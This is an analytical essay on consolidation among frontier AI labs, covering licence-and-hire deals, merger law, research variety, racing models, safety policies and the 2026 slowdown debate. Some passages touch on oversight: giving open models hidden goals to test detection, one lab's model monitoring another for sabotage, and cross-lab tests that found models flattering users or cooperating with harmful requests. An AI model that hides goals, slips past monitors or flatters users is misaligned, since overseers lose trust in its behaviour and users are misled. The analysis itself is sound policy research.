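US law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets and wait before completing them. Hiring people doesn't count as a purchase, and a nonexclusive licence generally doesn't either, so a licence-and-hire deal can go ahead without the waiting period. Antitrust agencies can still challenge it afterwards, because the ban on anticompetitive acquisitions also covers deals that nobody had to report. They would have to persuade a court that the licence and the hiring together amounted to an acquisition.

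In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger. It reasoned that a business can consist mainly of a team and its know-how, and that Microsoft had acquired one by hiring almost all of Inflection's team and obtaining the right to use its technology. The CMA cleared the deal after its initial review because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users and its models put little competitive pressure on Microsoft or other developers.

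The ruling established that such deals can be mergers in the UK, but the reason for clearing this one should worry anyone who wants more labs, because a start-up with few users will nearly always look unimportant to competition, even if its researchers could have built a frontier model two years later. To account for this, regulators would have to judge what the team might have achieved, and there is rarely much evidence.

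Elsewhere, regulators lacked jurisdiction. The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but it was too small for automatic EU review. Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine it, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology firm Illumina, that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. In November 2024, Germany's competition authority said it too considered the deal a merger, but Inflection had too little business in Germany for the authority to act.

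In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly looked into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024, and the Justice Department reportedly looked into Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency would examine whether companies were using such hiring to avoid merger review. No US court had decided the question by then.

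Existing stakes in labs complicate any future purchase. The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so their partnership did not qualify for a merger review. If Microsoft took control of OpenAI in a rescue, that could itself be a merger. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma (2026) argues that regulators should unwind such stakes now, so that one company's failure doesn't spread to its partners. This would make the labs more independent in good times, but it would also remove the shareholders with the strongest reason to rescue one of them in a slump.

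### The failing-firm defence

A rival that wants to buy a large lab would normally face a presumption of harm under the US merger thresholds. The failing-firm defence is a way around it. If the lab would close anyway, the argument goes, competition loses nothing from the purchase. US agencies ask for evidence on three points:

1. The lab will soon be unable to pay its debts.
2. It could not reorganise successfully in bankruptcy.
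3. It has looked in good faith for another buyer that would harm competition less, and found none.

The EU and the UK apply similar tests for the failing-firm defence. Companies seldom meet them in normal times, because a well-known firm can usually find another investor. In a bust, many labs could run short of money at once and only a few large companies could still buy them, so regulators would hear the defence much more often.

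The largest labs would find it hard to use the failing-firm defence, because its second condition is that the company could not successfully reorganise in bankruptcy. In Chapter 11 a company can reject contracts that cost it too much, leaving the other side with a claim for damages that may recover only part of what it is owed. Character.AI rejected an office agreement this way. OpenAI could in principle do the same with some of its compute contracts, and a company with $50 billion of annualised revenue and lighter commitments might well survive on its own. A lab with little revenue would meet the condition more easily, but its purchase would matter less for competition.

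Disney was the only bidder at the start of Character.AI's auction, but a search for other buyers ended with a venture fund winning the app and a second bidder in reserve. An auction for a frontier lab would attract fewer such funds, because the winner would have to pay for compute as well as the company.

A company's prospects can also change during a merger review. In April 2020 the CMA provisionally accepted that the food delivery company Deliveroo would collapse without an investment from Amazon, because the pandemic had cut off its other funding. By June Deliveroo's finances had improved and the CMA dropped that reasoning, though it later cleared the investment on other grounds. An AI lab could recover just as quickly if investors regained confidence, but if a regulator had already approved its sale while it was struggling, the market would have permanently lost a competitor.

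Closing a lab can harm competition less than selling it to a rival. Suppose three labs have 40%, 30% and 30% of a market, and one of the smaller two fails. If the largest buys it and keeps its customers, the shares become 70% and 30%, and the HHI is 5,800. If the failed lab closes and its customers split in proportion to the survivors' size, the shares are about 57% and 43%, and the HHI is roughly 5,100. The failed lab's researchers could also spread across several companies or start a new one. The case for a sale is stronger if closing would destroy something useful, such as a model that customers depend on or a team that works well together.

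A failing lab's team may leave before a regulator decides whether to allow a merger. Merger reviews take months, and Character.AI lost three-quarters of its staff within weeks. A rival that expected the failing-firm defence to be rejected could instead hire the lab's best researchers, take a nonexclusive licence to its technology and let the rest of the company close. Regulators would then have no merger to review unless they treated the hiring itself as one, as the CMA did with Inflection.

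## What fewer labs would mean for the range of research

When a lab leaves the frontier, most of its researchers find new jobs but usually work on their new employer's ideas. If the old lab was the only one trying a particular approach, nobody may try it again for years. The harm consolidation would do to research therefore depends on how much the labs' approaches differ, and the leading labs' approaches look quite similar.

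### The case for parallel efforts

The classic argument for funding several research efforts at once comes from the economist Richard Nelson, who studied Air Force projects at the RAND Corporation. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

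Nelson's better-known 1961 paper illustrates this with a fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer reviews in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes 20 months, while finishing a poor one costs $100 million and takes 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at once, then finishes a good one if it has one.

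| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90m | 58 months |
| 2 | $88m | 51 months |
| 3 | $91m | 46 months |
| 4 | $96m | 44 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. The second costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average at the next stage. With more than two prototypes, the Air Force pays more to finish sooner. If each month of delay costs it $1 million, the best number of prototypes is three.

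Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Building as many as three prototypes in turn, and stopping at the first good one, costs only about $80 million but takes 66 months. Parallel efforts mainly save time, so they are worth most when success would be very valuable and any single approach will probably fail.

The same reasoning applies to labs looking for a breakthrough. If *k* labs try independent approaches, each with a probability *p* of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

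probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each lab's chance of success, *p*, is 10%, five labs have a 41% chance of at least one success and three labs have 27%. But the three remaining labs would probably have larger budgets. If that raised *p* to 15%, their combined chance would be 39%. They would need about 16% each to match five labs.

The effect depends largely on how the remaining labs spend the extra money. Suppose the combined budget stays the same, so each of the three has two-thirds more to spend. If they fund further independent approaches with the same odds, each lab's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.9^(5/3), or 16%, and the chance that at least one lab succeeds doesn't change. If they expand their existing approaches instead, only three approaches remain, and the larger budgets may or may not make up for the lost ones.

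A single organisation can also run parallel efforts, as the American atomic bomb programme did. In 1942 the US government was backing five ways of producing material for the bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. Scherer notes that the ranking of their perceived prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The government abandoned one, the centrifuge, in November 1942 because it was too hard to get working, but poorer countries later came to prefer centrifuges. One very large lab could preserve as much variety as five smaller ones, but only if it kept paying for approaches it currently thought second best.

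### When labs make the same bet

The formula overstates the value of extra labs if they all succeed or fail for the same reasons. Suppose there is a probability *c* that the labs are all relying on the same idea, in which case they share one result. Otherwise their results are independent. The chance of at least one success is then:

c × p + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

| Chance that labs share one result (*c*) | Five labs, *p* = 10% | Three labs, *p* = 10% | Three labs, *p* = 15% |
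|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 19% | 27% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Once *c* is above about a third, three well-funded labs are more likely to find the breakthrough than five poorer ones. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why the number of labs is a poor measure of the range of research.

The effect on the range of research can depend heavily on which lab leaves. If four of five labs follow one approach, the fifth follows another, and each approach independently has a 10% chance of working, there is a 19% chance that at least one works. That chance stays at 19% if one of the four similar labs closes, but falls to 10% if the fifth lab does. Customers might hardly notice the loss of the fifth lab, because it may have no product yet.

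### How much AI research has narrowed

The best-known study of variety in AI research, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020), measured the mix of topics in AI preprints with several metrics. Variety grew at first, as researchers applied deep learning to new problems, then stagnated and perhaps began to fall. Companies' research was narrower than universities' and concentrated on areas useful to digital businesses, such as language, computer vision and information retrieval. Smaller universities may have helped to preserve variety.

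Companies also contribute to a growing share of leading AI research. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. If companies explore fewer topics than universities, a shift of talent and compute to companies would probably narrow the range of topics studied.

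Hardware also narrows the range of research. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks spent decades out of favour partly because ordinary processors ran them slowly. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. More labs would not remove this bias if they all rented similar chips. Chip designers now also build their products around the models that already dominate.

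More recent studies suggest that the narrowing has continued. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI research into 150 topics and measures how unequally papers are spread across them. Inequality fell until around 2012, when deep learning took off, and has risen since. 45 topics are growing in popularity and 34 are declining. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from over 20 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Work on language models has grown exponentially, while older areas such as neural machine translation have stagnated or declined.

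A topic's share of papers can fall without fewer people working on it. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 2,445 papers at five leading conferences in 2017 and nearly 19,800 in 2025. A topic whose share fell from 4% to 1% over that period would still have grown from about 98 papers a year to about 198. Unfashionable ideas may therefore get more attention than they used to, at least at the scale a university can afford.

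None of this shows that having fewer labs would narrow research. Research began to narrow when deep learning started to work much better than the alternatives, which gave researchers good reasons to switch to it, and the narrowing continued while many new labs were entering the field. Published papers are also a poor guide to what frontier labs are doing now, because the labs keep so much of their work secret.

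### How alike the labs' models are

Comparing models avoids the problem of secrecy, since anyone can test their answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports a result in the same direction, using a different measure that adjusts for chance agreement.

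*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion. The paper suggests that the errors are correlated because the models share much of their training data, get similar habits from similar fine-tuning, and all use the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models.

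These correlations are less impressive than they look. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question because they knew nothing would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the answers had probably also leaked into the training data.

A high rate of agreement therefore means little without a sensible baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about models being too alike can change drastically depending on the baseline, models and questions used. For example, if a question has one very tempting wrong answer, independent models will often choose it. Kim and colleagues' result is stronger evidence than the forecasting study because it compares which wrong answer the models chose, but it also depends on how tempting those answers were.

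Similar answers are also only indirect evidence of similar research. Two labs could use completely different methods and still make the same mistakes if both trained on the public internet. The comparison is most useful for judging what customers get. A business that buys models from three labs to check their answers against one another gets less protection than it would if the models' mistakes were independent.

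### Whether the leading labs pursue different directions

The leading labs' general methods are well known and similar. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large transformers to predict text and other data, fine-tune them with human or AI feedback, and then use reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on tasks such as programming, where software can check the result. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic released reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now also building agents and using their models to speed up AI research.

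Each lab has a strong reason to pursue the same research approach as the others. If that approach stalls, every lab stalls and none loses its position. But a lab that spends half its compute on something unusual and fails will fall behind, and its investors may not pay for another attempt. Competition between similar labs can therefore reduce the variety of research as well as increase it.

The labs' research does differ, especially at Google. Vipra and Korinek note that Google Brain researchers developed the transformer and that DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, created AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Google merged the two groups in 2023. The labs may also differ more than outsiders can tell in how they generate data or design rewards. But there is no public evidence that closing one of the three would end a fundamentally different line of work on general AI.

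### New labs with other bets

Several prominent researchers have left large companies to pursue other approaches. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, to build AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. AMI is building world models, which learn how physical surroundings change so that a machine can predict the effects of its actions.

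LeCun favours joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA system compresses what a camera records into a compact description and predicts how that description will change, without predicting every pixel. A robot can plan by using these predictions to compare possible actions and choose the one with the best expected result. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a system that raised the success rate on tasks involving physical contact from 28.6% with earlier JEPA systems to 89.7%, and on long tasks from 10.9% to 46.2%. When the robots had to imitate demonstrations, though, the system was only competitive with established methods. AMI was still in a "research and building phase" in September, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

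Some world models are closer to the leaders' methods. Atlas, a world model from Fei-Fei Li's start-up World Labs, generates images, video and 3D scenes. It is a transformer, and its performance improves with more training compute, according to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026). If that trend holds, labs working on world models will eventually need the same chips as labs working on language, and in similar quantities.

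Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has taken a different approach, looking for a learning process closer to the brain's. Sutskever thinks that more data and compute still help but are unlikely to bring another fundamental leap, and that current models generalise far worse than people do, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese-language report. SSI had published no research by late August, when investors' hints set off rumours that its first model was close.

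SSI had raised $7 billion before Nvidia agreed in July to invest a reported $5 billion more. The deal should increase SSI's compute tenfold within a year, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Nvidia had rare access to SSI's secret research before investing, according to 余's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026). The investment is therefore some evidence that SSI has found something promising, though Nvidia also had a commercial motive, because SSI had mainly used Google's TPUs.

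Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop is the newest of these labs, and its strategy is the closest to the leaders'. Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, all formerly of Google, founded it in August 2026 to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. By December it had 43 staff and $1.2 billion, according to Dean's *Our Seed Round* (2026). Its agents propose changes to its models and infrastructure, run experiments, and use the results to make further changes. They have completed more than 5,000 such loops. Dean estimates that the company is at least ten times as productive per person as other organisations the team has seen, but doesn't explain how it measures this.

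Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, describes Discovery Loop's aim as AI that runs experiments, which Anthropic is already using its models to do. Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*, reports that Noeri, a lab founded by Stanford professors, raised $110 million in November for self-improving AI. These labs add people and perhaps better methods, but in the earlier calculation they would count as more attempts at an approach the leaders are already trying. AMI and SSI add more variety because they could succeed even if scaling up today's language models stopped working.

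Together the four labs have raised about $14 billion, which is plenty for testing ideas at small scale. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that Sutskever helped create, started the deep learning boom and was trained on two gaming chips. Some ideas, however, show their value only in a very large model. A small lab that can't afford to train one has to persuade a large lab to test its idea, and with fewer large labs, it is less likely to find one that is interested.

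### Schumpeter against Arrow

Economists have long disagreed about whether large firms help or hinder innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms can pay for risky research out of their profits and survive its failures, and that the prospect of dominance gives them a reason to try. Kenneth Arrow replied in the 1960s that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitive firm does, because the profits from the invention replace profits the monopolist already earns.

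Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year from its current models, and a new method would earn $12 billion a year but make those models worthless. The lab would gain only $2 billion a year by switching, while a newcomer would gain the full $12 billion. If the method costs $5 billion a year, only the newcomer has a reason to pursue it. But if the lab expects a newcomer to succeed, it stands to lose its $10 billion anyway, so it has a strong reason to develop the method first. Arrow's argument is therefore most worrying when a few labs share a profitable method and no outsider can afford to challenge them.

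Jamison (2026) takes Schumpeter's side in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Jamison argues that innovation determines which firms become large, so judging innovation by the number of firms gets the causality backwards. The essay also reviews studies of mergers. In some industries, research spending falls relative to sales after a merger, but largely because sales rise. In pharmaceuticals, the apparent fall in research disappears once studies account for why firms chose to merge. Mergers in hard drives and cloud computing often coincided with more research or better results, and after large technology companies bought technologies, other firms used and cited those technologies more often.

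This is a reasonable answer to the claim that large firms stop innovating, although the essay names no individual studies and gives none of their figures. It is a much weaker answer to concerns about variety, because research spending and patents measure how much firms innovate, and a merged lab could spend twice as much on half as many approaches. Jamison also argues that start-ups innovate more when they hope for a buyer, and that venture capital follows acquisitions. But this incentive could reduce variety, because start-ups would tend to build what a few large companies wanted to buy.

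Frontier AI offers some support for each side. Google paid for years of research that led to the transformer and AlphaFold, and its parent, Alphabet, is now an investor in Discovery Loop. But LeCun had access to Meta's enormous budget and still left to pursue world models. Large companies can clearly fund long research, but they seem less willing to put most of their compute behind an idea that would replace their main products.

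The position paper *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues for another way to preserve variety. Software called a router would send each request to the most suitable of thousands of specialised models, using ratings from independent "judge" models. Small developers could then find customers without building a model that does everything. Several of the paper's authors work for Martian, which develops such routers. The proposal might support many specialised products, but most would probably be adaptations of existing open-weight models, so it would do little for new approaches to general AI.

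### Variety in safety research

Safety research depends on access as much as on money. Normally, only a model's developer can study how a dangerous behavior emerged during training, because this requires the training data and intermediate versions of the model. The developer also has the records of real conversations in which misuse may appear, and only it can test a new safety method on its largest training runs. If a lab closes, there may be no one who can continue this work on its models.

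General methods survive more easily if the lab has published them. For example, OpenAI researchers published a proposal in 2018 for safety by debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is more convincing. The proposal's lead author, Geoffrey Irving, later worked on related ideas at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. SSI treats safety and capability as one technical problem, which may be a valuable alternative, but as long as it publishes nothing, other labs can't use its work to make their own models safer.

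Outsiders can examine the calculations inside an open-weight model, retrain it, or deliberately give it a hidden goal and test whether a detection method finds it. They can also repeat one another's experiments without asking a company for permission. But open-weight models are usually months behind the frontier, and their developers seldom publish all the training data. Outsiders could not use them to study a dangerous ability that appears only in the strongest closed models. If models from different labs are similar, results from open models are more likely to apply to closed ones, so similarity has at least one advantage for safety.

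This work depends on labs that publish their models' parameters. If a funding shortage led Moonshot and DeepSeek to stop publishing theirs, outside safety research could lose more than it would if a frontier lab closed whose models outsiders could never inspect. Public compute could help researchers run large open models, but someone would still have to train those models.

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and other companies formed an alliance to build and share open-source AI security tools, according to 余. The frontier labs OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among its founding members. The alliance could spread useful defences widely, but without these labs it has no obvious way to test its tools on their unreleased models.

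Having several labs also helps with monitoring, because one lab's model can check another's work. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, 5% do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate the diversity of such a system. The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found make this a serious concern, although their study measured answers to test questions, not failures to notice sabotage. With a single frontier lab, the choice would be between a monitor from that lab, which may share the model's blind spots, and a weaker one from another developer.

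## Whether fewer labs would race less and take more care

A lab that spends an extra month testing a model may lose a month of sales, and perhaps first place, to a rival that skipped the tests. If every lab worries about this, they will all test less than they would like. Consolidation could ease that pressure, but it would also leave customers with fewer alternatives when a lab makes a mistake.

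### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
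- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds only one point to a team's score, so when μ is large, skill mostly decides the race.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε × *s* × *e*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

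s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

When μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are five.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, the two teams choose complete safety. A company that owns part of a rival gains when the rival wins, so Google, which owns part of Anthropic, should be slightly less willing to take risks to beat it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study another way of sharing the prize, in which labs promise to give away much of any enormous profit.

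### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
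| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

The race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot for winning. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

When teams know everyone's capability, the strongest always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second-best team divided by the enmity between teams (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, a team that leads its only rival by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while a team that leads the closest of four rivals by 0.4 chooses 0.8. Two well-matched labs can therefore race harder than five uneven ones. Extra teams add danger only because they are likely to narrow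 the gap between the leader and the second-best team.

Today's frontier labs are closest to this case, because they can test each other's released systems but not unreleased ones. If the model is right, the exit of Meta or SpaceXAI would hardly affect how careful the leaders are. The exit of the second-placed lab would matter much more, provided the third was well behind.

### Races in which labs can respond

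The teams in this model choose their safety level once and can't react to one another. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that such a model can't account for what rivals observe or whether they coordinate. When firms can respond to one another, information may make the race safer.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the better firm's AI gets ahead of it. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, two equally advanced firms both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever if:

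yearly risk from racing > (1 − g) × profit growth from racing

Here, *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If racing makes each firm's profits grow by 20% a year and *g* is 0.5, both firms prefer the slower pace once racing carries a risk of more than about 10% a year.

That preference doesn't guarantee that the firms will slow down. When the risk is low, they race. When it is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, restraint can last and unconditional racing can't. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* similarly finds that firms that can't monitor each other well end up in a war of attrition, even though each would stop if the other did. The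 labs' growing use of unreleased models for their own research therefore makes restraint harder, although secrecy would be a benefit in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Both of these later models have only two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the number of labs. In its model, each lab divides its compute between serving customers, safety work and research that makes its AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains from reaching the end early, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business.

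| | Compute for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| One rule that binds three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These percentages aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the reward for speed so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The comparison between rows is more useful. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, less than a third as much as the common rule does. If one lab alone slows to the rule's pace, its two rivals slow only a little and the risk falls to 57%.

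Devoting more compute to safety also reduces the risk less than one might expect. When Gan raises the share of compute that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs take some of that compute from customers and race faster, so the risk falls only to 54%.

One experiment complicates the idea that uneven races are safer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They took their opponent's last move into account, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A struggling lab might behave the same way, but a simple game is weak evidence about how a company with lawyers, customers and a reputation would act.

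### What labs have done so far

Labs seem to time their releases with rivals in mind. Korinek and Vipra noticed in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly released an update soon after losing first place on a popular ranking, for example when Google overtook it in early August that year. But this doesn't show that OpenAI cut its testing short, because it may have already had a finished model.

Changes to safety policies are stronger evidence, because labs have given competition as a reason for them. In April 2025 OpenAI amended its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it wouldn't add much to the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise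 to stop training if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that stopping would do little good while competitors carried on. Both labs have made some of their precautions depend on what rivals do, as the racing models predict.

Labs don't always put speed first, as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos showed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but it found little evidence on how well they work in the long term.

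There is no sign yet that losing a competitor slows the others down. As xAI fell behind between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic's progress sped up and leads at the frontier stayed short. This is a poor test, since AI was also accelerating research and three strong labs remained.

### One failure, more users

Vipra and Korinek accept that a lab with few rivals may invest more in safety, but they warn that a fault in a widely used model could spread through the whole economy. Suppose each lab has a 1% chance per year of a fault that makes its models unusable. If one lab serves everyone, all customers lose service in 1% of years. If three labs serve a third of customers each, some lab fails in about 3% of years, but the other two can take over at least some of its work. All three would fail in the same year only once in a million years if their failures were independent. In practice, a shared failure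 would be more likely than that, because the labs' models make similar mistakes.

Having more labs, however, raises the risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone, whichever lab caused it. If three labs each have a 1% chance of causing one, the total risk is about 3%, compared with 1% for a single such lab. People who worry mostly about losing control of AI therefore have reason to want fewer labs, while those more worried about outages and faulty advice have reason to want more.

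Competition also gives a lab a reason to fix an unreliable model, because a customer such as a bank can switch to a rival. It does much less to prevent harm to people who aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the harm from fake intimate images falls on the victims rather than the developer, and the victims usually aren't the developer's customers, so they can't punish it by leaving.

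A competitor also has the skill and the motive to find faults that a lab has missed or would rather not publicise. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, including cases in which models flattered users or cooperated with harmful requests. A sole frontier lab would have no peer to test its models. Vipra and Korinek therefore think that regulators should set safety and quality standards for the most capable models, somewhat as they do for public utilities.

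### The call for a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would need.

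Amodei wanted the US government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss their pace without breaking competition law. Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

Critics suspected the leading labs of protecting themselves from competition. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports their argument that a slowdown would strengthen the frontier labs just as many others were trying to catch up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. The Trump administration also criticized the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators as "moat-digging", according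 to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders depends on who has to slow down. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had to, other labs would gain ground. If every lab had to slow by the same proportion, the leaders would stay ahead, and they would keep selling their existing models while spending less on new ones. A limit on how capable models may become would restrict the leaders first and let others catch up. It would entrench the leaders mainly if it came with tests or licences that only large companies could afford.

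The critics are right that the leading labs have a stake in the design, and a waiver that let them write the rules in private would be a bad idea. But that stake doesn't show that the safety concern is insincere, since a lab can believe in a danger and also profit from the remedy.

On September 29 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, teams that check those controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, stay optimistic and police themselves. Gan expects the accord to have no effect on speed, because each lab still gains as much as before from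 going faster.

### What competition law allows

On September 18, before the accord, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which could leave customers paying for worse products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. It quotes Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

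The case rests on the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. The Act applies even when the companies remain separate, so the case doesn't involve merger law. The subscribers have to show an agreement. Companies may legally watch each other and make similar choices, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required such complaints to include facts that suggest they did more than that. Amodei's remark could help either side, because it suggests that Anthropic knew an agreement might be illegal, but also that it hadn't made one yet. The subscribers may also struggle to prove harm, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models within two months of the lawsuit.

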